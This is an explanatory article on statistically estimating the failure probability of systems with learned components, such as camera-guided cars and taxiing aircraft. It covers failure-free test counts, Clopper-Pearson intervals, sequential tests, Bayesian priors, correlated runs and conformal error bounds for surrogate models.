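# Statistical assessment of whole-system behaviour when some components are learned

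## What is estimated when part of a system is learned

Many machines and programs combine ordinary engineering with a model trained on data. A car brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian in a camera image. A neural network is a function with millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. An aircraft uses the output of another such network to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A language model handles a request by calling search engines, databases and other software. In each system, the network or language model is the learned component, because its behaviour comes from data rather than from an engineer's instructions. Statistical assessment of the whole system means estimating, from a sample of its behaviour, how often it does something it must not do. The sample can come from simulation, test tracks, trials with human users or records of everyday use.

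### The loop and the quantity of interest

The taxiing aircraft is a convenient case because it has few parts. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera that photographs the taxiway, a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from the picture, and a controller that turns the estimate into a steering command. The aircraft then moves according to its physical dynamics, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position. This is a closed loop, meaning that the system's actions change what it senses next. If the network places the aircraft a metre too far left, the controller steers right, and the next picture shows the taxiway from an angle that may be rare in the training data.

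A language model with tools works in the same kind of loop, but it acts on files and web services instead of a road. If it deletes the wrong file at its third step, every later step takes place in a directory without that file.

A run is one complete execution of the system from a starting condition to an end; many authors call it a trajectory or a trace. Outside influences act throughout a run. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather, and treats failure as the result of a sequence of these disturbances. A system-level property is a statement that is either true or false of a complete run. For the aircraft, the property is |cte| ≤ d at every moment, where cte (the cross-track error) is the distance from the centre line and d is a limit that depends on the pavement's width. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a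 failure as any violation of the property.

Whether failures are common depends on where and when the system runs. The operating distribution, D, is the set of probabilities with which starting conditions, environments and inputs occur in use. Software engineers know it as the operational profile, the term in Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. The failure probability is then

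p = Pr(a random run from D violates the property).

The failure probability depends on both the system and the distribution of conditions it operates in, so the same car has a different failure probability in Phoenix in June than in Oslo in January.

### Why the requirement falls on the whole system

A programmer can state exactly what a sorting routine must return. The corresponding requirement for a pedestrian detector, "detect every pedestrian", is hard to state formally because the detector's input is a grid of pixel values. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a formal logic needs named objects and predicates, and a pixel array supplies none. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that checking the requirement is also circular. To check it on an image, one must know whether the image contains pedestrians and where, and a procedure that determined this from the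 pixels without error would already have solved the problem for which the engineers trained a network.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) proposed that engineers specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system rather than the behaviour of its learned component. For example, the requirement "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" refers to positions and speeds, which instruments can measure, and does not mention a neural network. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a software toolkit that follows this approach by analysing a perception component inside the closed loop against a requirement on the system.

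Judging each run still requires knowing where the pedestrian really was. A simulator has this information because it put the pedestrian there. *CAMUS* uses this information, but "pedestrian" then means whatever the simulator draws. Mitra and colleagues regard true positions from instrumented real-world experiments as more expensive but reasonably accessible.

System-level properties also need careful wording. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" and points out that it combines perceiving, deciding and executing, each of which needs its own kind of description. Taken literally, the rule is also satisfied by a car that drives on because its detector missed the pedestrian, since the car has not "seen" anyone. A usable system-level property has to refer to the pedestrian's presence, not to the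 detector's output.

### Component accuracy does not fix system behaviour

A learned component's accuracy on stored images does not by itself measure how the whole system behaves. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to react. A single detection is enough to make the car brake, so it crashes only if the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten.

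If the misses are independent, the chance of a crash is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. If instead they share one cause, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, which is present in 10% of encounters and hides the pedestrian in every frame, the chance is 0.1. The crash rates differ by a factor of a billion, although the detector's score is the same in both cases.

Intermediate cases are easy to construct. If low sun blinds the detector completely in 1% of encounters, and the detector misses about 9.1% of frames, independently, in the rest, the overall miss rate is again 10% and the crash probability is almost exactly 0.01. A 10% miss rate in each frame is compatible with any crash probability from zero to 0.1. Narrowing this range requires knowing how misses depend on each other across the frames of an encounter, and counting errors over shuffled images discards that information.

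The same problem arises between components. Bensalem and colleagues accept a single error rate for the perception component if its failures are uncorrelated with failures elsewhere in the system. Where they expect a correlation, they recommend a statement about the particular input instead. Many of the methods that Mitra and colleagues survey model perception one image at a time, so they omit any cause that persists across frames unless the modeller adds it to the state.

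Errors differ in consequence as well as in timing. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that builds on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, studies a car that must stop at a crosswalk when a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop there otherwise. The chapter's calculations start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector gives each output for each true class. They show that maximising recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, need not make the system safer. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily tends to report more that do not exist, and each needless stop violates the requirement not to stop when nobody is waiting.

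*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that, in systems with large pretrained models, one model's strong benchmark performance does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. Component tests can still contribute to an estimate for the whole system, but only together with a model of how errors combine.

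### The usual form of a guarantee

A statistical guarantee about a whole system usually reads: with confidence 1 − δ over the sample, the failure probability is at most ε under distribution D. In symbols,

Pr over samples [ Pr over runs from D (violation) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Two probabilities are nested here, an inner one about the system in use and an outer one about the study.

For the braking car, let ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, and let D cover daytime approaches to crosswalks in one city. The inner part then bounds the crash rate at one per thousand approaches. Because the bound applies to each approach, a fleet that makes 100,000 approaches a day could average 100 crashes a day without exceeding it. Whether ε is small enough depends on how much harm is acceptable, which sampling cannot determine.

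The outer part accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, such as when a team happens to test on a run of easy days. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), which writes β for δ, describes the second number as a bound on the probability that such a sample invalidates the first. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, explain it by repetition. If many teams each collected their own data and calculated a bound by the same procedure, at least 95% of their bounds would be true in the long run.

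The 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be true. It is not the probability that the car is safe. The failure probability p is a fixed, unknown number, so the bound from any one study is either true or false. Saying "there is a 95% chance that p is below 0.001" would require a prior distribution for p, which this form of guarantee does not use. Li and colleagues warn that researchers often misread confidence intervals. A higher confidence level also does not mean a safer system. For example, a study can establish with 99.9999% confidence that a car crashes in no more than a fifth of its runs.

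The outer probability can be over a sample of something other than test runs. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee of this nested form in which the outer probability is over the data used to build a probabilistic model of the system, while the inner probability is still over complete runs.

In the simplest design, the evaluator runs the system repeatedly and counts failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for control policies whose inner workings the evaluator cannot inspect. It bounds the failure probability p with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is derived from the exact binomial distribution and has coverage of at least 1 − δ for every sample size and every value of p. It rejects the common approximate intervals because their true coverage falls well below the nominal level when p is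 close to 0 or 1, and a safe system should have p close to 0. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee requires independent runs from one fixed distribution.

### How this differs from a proof

In formal verification, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, the engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property. A program then checks whether the property holds and answers yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. A yes means that the property holds in every run the two models allow. In reachability analysis, one such method, the program computes a region that includes every state the system could reach and certifies that the region contains no failure state. Formal verification does not require an operating distribution or produce an error rate.

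A statistical guarantee does not cover every case. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats this as a real drawback for some safety-critical uses, since the inner probability covers most cases but not the entire state space. The remaining cases can also be clustered. If one approach in two thousand ends in a crash and all the crashes happen at one junction when the sun is low, the bound of 0.001 holds for the city as a whole but understates the risk to people who cross at that junction. Attackers are a worse problem because they choose the inputs, so D no longer describes them.

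For most systems with a large learned component, though, nobody can produce the proof. Bensalem and colleagues say that verification methods that compute approximate bounds can handle about 10,000 hidden neurons (the network's internal computing units), while the networks engineers use have many millions. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still reported severe problems of scale and specification for large models. Modelling the environment may be harder still. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, and a model loose enough to include everything would produce too many spurious errors for verification to be useful.

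Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a deterministic guarantee is infeasible in practice, though they grant that a statistical one is weaker. Their conclusion seems right for city streets but is less clear for narrower tasks, since Mitra and colleagues list several non-probabilistic results for lane keeping, taxiing and automated landing. Those results rest on simplified models of the camera, the network or the surroundings, so a proof applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the model is accurate.

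### The conditions behind a guarantee

Li and colleagues make this dependence explicit. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and the data behind it. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in its real environment. Assumptions link the two:

abstract guarantee + assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

If an assumption fails, the study no longer gives a reason to think the system is safe, although it may still be. The main example is the assumption of no distribution shift, which means that the observations in use follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. Engineers can test this assumption and may find that it is false.

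An estimate from sampled runs depends on several such assumptions. The runs must be independent; a thousand simulated approaches that all reuse one recorded sunset carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. They must come from the distribution of actual use, including its starting conditions. The verdict on each run must be correct. The system on the road must also be the one the engineers tested, a condition that is hard to meet because, as Mitra and colleagues observe, developers keep retraining their networks as new data arrive.

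Li and colleagues examined the assumptions stated in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (checks and interventions during operation). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and sorted the assumptions under 14 labels in four categories. An assumption can have more than one label, so the shares below are out of the 637 labels assigned. The last column applies each category to the braking car.

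| Category | Share | Assumptions it contains | A breach in the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | form of the mathematical model; its fidelity to the real system; regularity of the neural network; architecture of the network | the real car needs more road to stop than the modelled one |
| External constraints | 19.0% | environment and other agents; human behaviour; faults and tampering; fixed tools such as simulators | pedestrians run, and the simulated ones only walked |
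| Physical | 18.7% | physical dynamics; limits of the actuators; starting states; timing | the car approaches faster than in any test |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensing; perception | dirt on the lens hides the pedestrian for a second |

Perception assumptions were the smallest category, although a system with a learned detector would seem to depend on them most. They made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting feasibility or performance guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout, and authors mostly treated the network as part of a general model of the system. Many safety guarantees also held only for a declared region of starting states.

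These figures reflect what researchers report and are only a loose guide to how they build systems. Li and colleagues coded the papers by hand. They acknowledge that some assumptions about sensing and perception may have been counted under their broadest label, and suggest that page limits could explain some of the omissions. Still, a reader who wants to apply a guarantee can check only the stated assumptions.

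They also give an example of a sensing assumption done properly. Yang and Ozay proved that a controller is safe if the pattern of lost measurements stays within a stated limit, such as at most k missing in any m consecutive measurements. With m = 10 and k = 9, that condition rules out the ten-frame crash whatever the average miss rate, and an engineer can check recorded drives for violations.

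## Theory: how many runs a claim needs

When the assumptions behind a sampled estimate hold, each run is like a toss of a biased coin, with probability p of failure, and the number of runs a claim needs follows from a short probability calculation. The calculation is the same whether or not the system contains a neural network.

### Runs without a failure

The cheapest claim comes from a test in which nothing fails. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants to claim p ≤ ε has to worry about systems whose true p is above ε. The ones most likely to slip through have a p barely above ε, and even they pass all n runs with probability no greater than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The claim has confidence 1 − δ if this chance is at most δ:

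(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are −2.99573 and −0.0010005. Their quotient is 2,994.2, so the evaluator needs 2,995 runs. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, n is approximately 3/ε at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 4,603 runs, but a tenfold smaller ε takes ten times as many runs.

Systems that satisfy the claim often fail this test. A car with p = 0.0005, twice as safe as the claim requires, completes 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A car with p = 0.0001 does so 74% of the time. A team therefore needs a system several times safer than its claim to have a good chance of passing, and a single failure is weak evidence that the claim is false.

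### Runs with some failures

When failures do occur, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit for any count. After k failures in n runs, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0 the equation reduces to the formula for failure-free runs. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs to support p ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. For an interval with two ends, the evaluator puts δ/2 on each side; the lower end is the p at which k or more failures would have probability δ/2.

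Ten failures in 1,000 runs, for example, give a 95% interval from 0.48% to 1.83%. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.38% to 1.62%, and its upper limit is too low. With zero failures, the approximation gives an interval containing only 0%, even after just twenty runs.

Hoeffding's inequality answers a different planning question: how many runs put the observed failure share p̂ close to p, whatever p is? For n independent runs,

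Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Here ε is the margin of error on either side. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 3.68888 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Because the margin is squared, ±0.001 takes about 1.84 million runs.

These numbers are large because the inequality also has to hold at p = 0.5, where outcomes vary most. If p is about 0.01, the rate observed over a few hundred runs is usually within 0.01 of it, but nobody knows p beforehand. Hoeffding's bound is useful for choosing the number of runs in advance. It is also useful for graded results, such as the share of a task completed, because it applies to any score between 0 and 1. For pass-or-fail data, the exact binomial interval is usually much tighter.

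### Statistical model checking and the sequential test

Often an evaluator only needs to decide whether p is below a limit, not estimate its value. Statistical model checking makes that decision by sampling runs and checking a formally stated property on each. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that the evaluator only has to be able to execute the system, so the method also works for systems with infinitely many states, and different computers can do the runs in parallel. In its basic form, the method requires a property that can be decided on each run in finite time, such as "no collision within 60 seconds". Checking "no collision ever" needs further techniques.

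No practical test can distinguish a failure probability of 0.0199 from one of 0.0201, so the evaluator picks two values around the limit, say p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.03. H₀ is the hypothesis that p ≤ p₀ (acceptable), and H₁ is that p ≥ p₁ (unacceptable). The values between p₀ and p₁ form the indifference region, where either verdict will do. The evaluator also sets two error rates: α, the chance of rejecting an acceptable system, and β, the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. In this example, both are 0.05.

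A fixed design with these settings takes about 520 runs and accepts the system if it fails at most nine times. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test usually stops sooner, because it uses each result as it arrives:

1. Compute two thresholds, A = (1 − β)/α = 19 and B = β/(1 − α) = 1/19.
2. Start with a ratio of 1. After each run, multiply it by the probability of that result under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, about 0.98.
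3. If the ratio reaches A or more, stop and accept H₁. If it falls to B or less, stop and accept H₀. Otherwise do another run.

After m runs with f failures, the likelihood ratio is p₁ᶠ(1 − p₁)ᵐ⁻ᶠ / [p₀ᶠ(1 − p₀)ᵐ⁻ᶠ]. Legay and Delahaye write the test for the probability of success rather than failure, and they swap the two verdicts in their printed rule. The test must accept H₁ when the ratio is large, because a large ratio favours p₁.

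In the example, a system that never fails is accepted after 145 runs. Each failure adds about 54 to the number of passes needed for acceptance, and three failures in the first 20 runs are enough for rejection. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 290 runs on average if p = 0.01 and about 200 if p = 0.03. It takes longest inside the indifference region, where the effects of passes and failures on the test statistic largely offset each other.

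The thresholds A and B are approximate too. Wald proved that the two actual error rates add up to no more than α + β, so one of them can slightly exceed its target. Legay and Delahaye give an example from Håkan Younes's thesis with targets of 0.2 and 0.1. The theoretical upper bounds on the error rates are 0.222 and 0.125, but in 10,000 repetitions the rates were about 0.175 and 0.082.

### Choices that have no probabilities

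Sampling works only if every uncertain event has a probability. Many models also contain nondeterministic choices, which have no probabilities. For example, a specification may allow a pedestrian at the kerb to wait or run without giving the likelihood of each. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking cannot handle models that mix such choices with random events.

Suppose the car hits one in 10,000 pedestrians who wait and one in five who run. A simulator must choose whether the pedestrian waits or runs in each simulation. If it chooses each with equal probability, the estimated collision rate is about 0.1. If it makes one pedestrian in a hundred run, the estimate is about 0.002. Both estimates depend on the programmer's rule for choosing, and more simulations only make the estimate under that rule more precise.

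The meaningful quantity is the failure probability under the worst way of choosing, which is 0.2 here. The evaluator can sample each option separately if there is only one choice, but with a choice at every step the number of combinations grows exponentially, and plain sampling does not show which one is worst. The evaluator can instead estimate probabilities for the choices from data, which moves them into D, or search for the worst case by some other method.

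### Very low failure rates

For a system in continuous operation, the natural unit of testing is the hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is exp(−λt), and the failure-free requirement becomes t ≥ −ln δ / λ. Civil aviation standards require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

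The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. This figure implies that each aircraft flies roughly nine hours a day, or 10⁸ hours in all for the fleet. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own allowed failure rate.

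*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour flight. The mean time to failure is 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected time to observe r failures when testing n copies is that mean multiplied by r/n. Observing even one failure, which is far too few for a useful estimate, would take an expected 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

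Butler and Finelli then checked the obvious alternatives, one of which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment with a small program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded faults. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these values and extended it to the required level, 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that reads ten inputs a second. The line reached that level after 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

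Faster testing helps only if inputs are rare in use and quick to test. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller reads ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same rate would take at least as long as using it. Large-scale parallel simulation makes a millionfold speed-up less absurd now than in 1993. Importance sampling further reduces the number of runs by making failures more frequent in simulation and correcting for the change afterwards. With either method, the estimate depends on the simulator being right about events that occur once in 10¹⁰ hours.

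Redundancy could reduce the testing a claim needs, but the calculation depends on components failing independently. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one execution in a million, two fail together with probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, the system fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the same component failure rates allow a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and rejected independence at the 99% level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for all versions, which applies equally to neural detectors. For example, two networks are both likely to miss a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge in the evening.

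Road traffic has a less extreme target and the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, started from the 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With the mile as the run, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

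A hundred test cars that drive day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive once deaths do occur. To estimate the rate within 20%, a study must observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 8.8 billion miles. To show that cars which really are 20% safer than human drivers are safer at all, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, it must cover

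n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]² ≈ 11 billion miles,

where λ₀ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is the human rate, λ₁ = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ is the car's rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for 95% and 80%. More frequent events need far less driving:

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at or below the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
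| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A true 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The calculation is optimistic because it treats deaths as separate events, when one crash can kill several people. It also assumes the human rate is known and constant, although Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 in 1994. The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet. Three thousand cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in about five months, but a fleet that large is usually already carrying the public.

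These results show that testing can demonstrate moderate failure rates but not extremely low ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British guideline for nuclear plants under which assessors may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A claim at that level takes 29,956 failure-free demands, which is feasible if someone can generate realistic ones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

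### What prior evidence can contribute

None of these counts uses anything the evaluator knew before the first run. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that a design may give strong reasons to expect safety before anyone drives a mile, and that earlier mileage analyses left such knowledge out. The evaluator can include it through Bayesian inference, by describing their uncertainty about p as a prior distribution and updating it with the test results to get a posterior distribution.

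With a flat prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, n clean runs give

Pr(p ≤ ε | n clean runs) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

For ε = 0.001 this reaches 95% at 2,994 runs, one fewer than before, and the statement is now about p itself. Ghosh and André (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, use this calculation to judge possible reconstructions of a system's incomplete log. They require odds of 100,000 to 1 that a random reconstruction is safe with probability at least c, which for c = 0.99 takes 1,145 samples, all of them safe. They call c the confidence, although in the usual two-level guarantee it is the inner probability, 1 − ε. Their tool handled three case studies, one with a neural-network controller, in under 250 seconds each.

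Littlewood and Strigini used a similar prior for failure rates. If every rate λ is equally plausible at the start, then after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is one half when t = t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours without failure first.

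A stronger prior shortens the test, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer must already believe to give a system an even chance of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing without failure. In one of their solutions, the test raises the observer's probability only from 0.458 to 0.5.

Complete prior distributions are also hard to justify, since few engineers can say how likely p is to lie in every interval. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only partial knowledge, such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001". The result is the least favourable posterior given by any prior that fits this statement.

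A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that p ≤ 0.0001 and wants 95% posterior confidence that p ≤ 0.001. The least favourable prior puts weight θ exactly at 0.0001, where a good system is least likely to pass, and the remaining 1 − θ just above 0.001, where a bad one is most likely to. After n clean runs the odds in favour of the claim are

θ/(1 − θ) × (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ,

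and they must reach 19 to 1.

| Prior confidence that p ≤ 0.0001 | Clean runs needed to claim p ≤ 0.001 at 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |

With 90% prior confidence, the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the runs only about double them. With 50%, the conservative method needs more runs than the classical formula. If the assessor's prior statement is about the 0.001 limit itself, failure-free runs add no confidence, because the least favourable prior then puts its weight just above and just below the limit, and no test can distinguish the two.

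For cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. But that confidence needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method with n successes in n earlier projects, and nothing else known about it, justifies confidence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one. To reach 90%, a team needs eight earlier systems, all similar to the new one and all shown to meet the 0.0001 target. Each demonstration takes about 30,000 clean runs. Few teams that work with large neural networks could produce that record. The reply by Zhao and colleagues is mathematically sound, but it therefore helps mainly where independent evidence already exists, such as long service of a nearly identical system.

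### When the runs depend on each other

All the counts assume independence, and real tests often violate it. Runs share a road, a recorded scene, a season or a software fault. If every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the observed failure share is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent runs with the same precision, is therefore

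n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 3,000 runs and ρ = 0.01, n_eff is 97. More runs of the same kind hardly help, since n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, here 100. If the runs are correlated only within groups, the group size m replaces n in the denominator. A hundred recorded scenes with 30 runs each and ρ = 0.5 within a scene are equivalent to about 194 independent runs, and adding scenes raises that number much faster than adding runs to existing scenes.

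Correlation between runs is especially dangerous in a failure-free test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference with a model that has two unknowns: the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails when the previous one did. If the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, failures come in bursts of about ten, and the chance of a failure straight after a pass is 0.001 × 0.1 / 0.999, or about 0.0001. The system then completes 2,995 clean runs with probability 0.74, whereas the calculation for independent runs gives at most 0.05. Lowering the probability to 0.05 takes nearly 30,000 runs.

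For bursts of this kind, the variance of the failure share grows about nineteenfold, so the formula for n_eff implies about nineteen times as many runs, but the failure-free test needs only ten times as many. Effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it gives only a rough guide when put into the failure-free formula. A test with no failures also contains no information about how failures cluster, so the evaluator has to either limit the dependence between runs by design, for instance by drawing a fresh scene for every run, or assume a value for it.

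### Using the same runs twice

The bound also assumes that a single system is tested once. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a network, tests each in the car on the same 2,995 scenarios, and releases one that never failed. Each unacceptable version has up to a 5% chance of passing. If all twenty are just over the limit and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the team cannot claim 95% confidence in the version it releases.

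If the list of versions is fixed in advance, the team can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of versions. For 20 versions, δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and the formula gives 5,989 runs, about twice as many as with δ = 0.05. The correction does not work if the team studies the failures, retrains the network on them and tests again on the same scenarios, because the later versions then depend on the test. A network can learn those scenarios without improving on the rest of D. Conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one, has the same weakness if the team chooses the predictor using the same data that set the bound.

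Restarting the count after each failure is a less obvious form of reuse. A team that does this without changing the system will eventually see 2,995 clean runs in a row even if p = 0.001, on average after about 19,000 runs in total. The sequential test avoids this problem because its thresholds account for a possible decision after every run and its ratio still counts earlier failures.

Restarting the tests after a real change to the system is legitimate and, strictly speaking, necessary. *Safety Case Templates* requires all the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Developers who retrain a network every month therefore need 2,995 new runs each month, on scenarios not used to train the network or choose the version.

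## Learned predictors of whole-system behaviour and their error bounds

Counting failures records only whether each run failed. A car that stops five metres before a pedestrian and a car that stops five centimetres before her both pass, although the second would probably have hit her on a slightly wetter road. An evaluator who also records how close each run came to failure can fit a regression model that predicts this closeness from the starting conditions. The evaluator then measures the model's errors on runs not used to fit it and allows for them in every prediction.

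### From pass or fail to a margin

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. Its formulas start from comparisons ("distance ≥ 2 m") and join them with "and", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until". For any run, each formula also has a robustness value, or margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use the standard rules:

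- The margin of f ≥ c is f − c, and "not" reverses the sign.
- The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the stated period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 m from an obstacle, and a sensor records distances of 9.0, 5.5, 3.1, 2.6 and 2.8 m during one run. The smallest is 2.6 m, so the margin is 2.6 − 2 = 0.6 m. A run whose smallest distance is 1.7 m has a margin of −0.3 m.

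Margins need care when a requirement mixes units. If the car must keep its distance and stay below a speed limit, the rule for "and" compares metres with metres per second. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour can change which part determines the margin, but it never changes the margin's sign.

### Fitting a surrogate model

Fan and colleagues put everything that varies between runs into a list of parameters, θ, such as the starting position, the sensor error or the time of a meal. They assume that the simulator always produces the same run from the same θ, so all the randomness comes from drawing θ. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

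1. Draw values of θ from the operating distribution, simulate a run for each, and compute its margin ρ.
2. Split the runs at random into two halves. Fit a regression μ̂(θ) to the first half. This is the surrogate model, a cheap substitute for the simulator.
3. For each run in the second half, compute the error |ρ − μ̂(θ)|. Sort these calibration errors and choose one of them as the allowance d.
4. Find the smallest and largest predictions, v_min and v_max, over a region of parameters. Label the region safe if v_min − d > 0 and unsafe if v_max + d < 0.
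5. If neither holds, split the region and repeat with new runs in each part. Label a part unknown if it becomes too small to split and is still undecided.

If the lowest predicted margin in a region is 0.8 m and the error bound d is 0.5 m, the lower limit is 0.3 m and the region counts as safe. If d were 1 m, the lower limit would be −0.2 m and the region would need splitting. The regression can be a quadratic function, a neural network or a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process also provides an uncertainty estimate at each point. Fan and colleagues got the smallest errors with Gaussian processes and used these uncertainty estimates to decide where to split.

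### The conformal bound

Conformal prediction supplies the allowance d. Suppose there are n calibration errors and one new run. If all n + 1 runs come independently from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, leaving ties aside. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), and in that case it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration error. For coverage of at least 1 − α, the evaluator needs k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α, so

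d = the k-th smallest calibration error, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, and it works for any regression method. An inaccurate surrogate has large errors, so its d is large.
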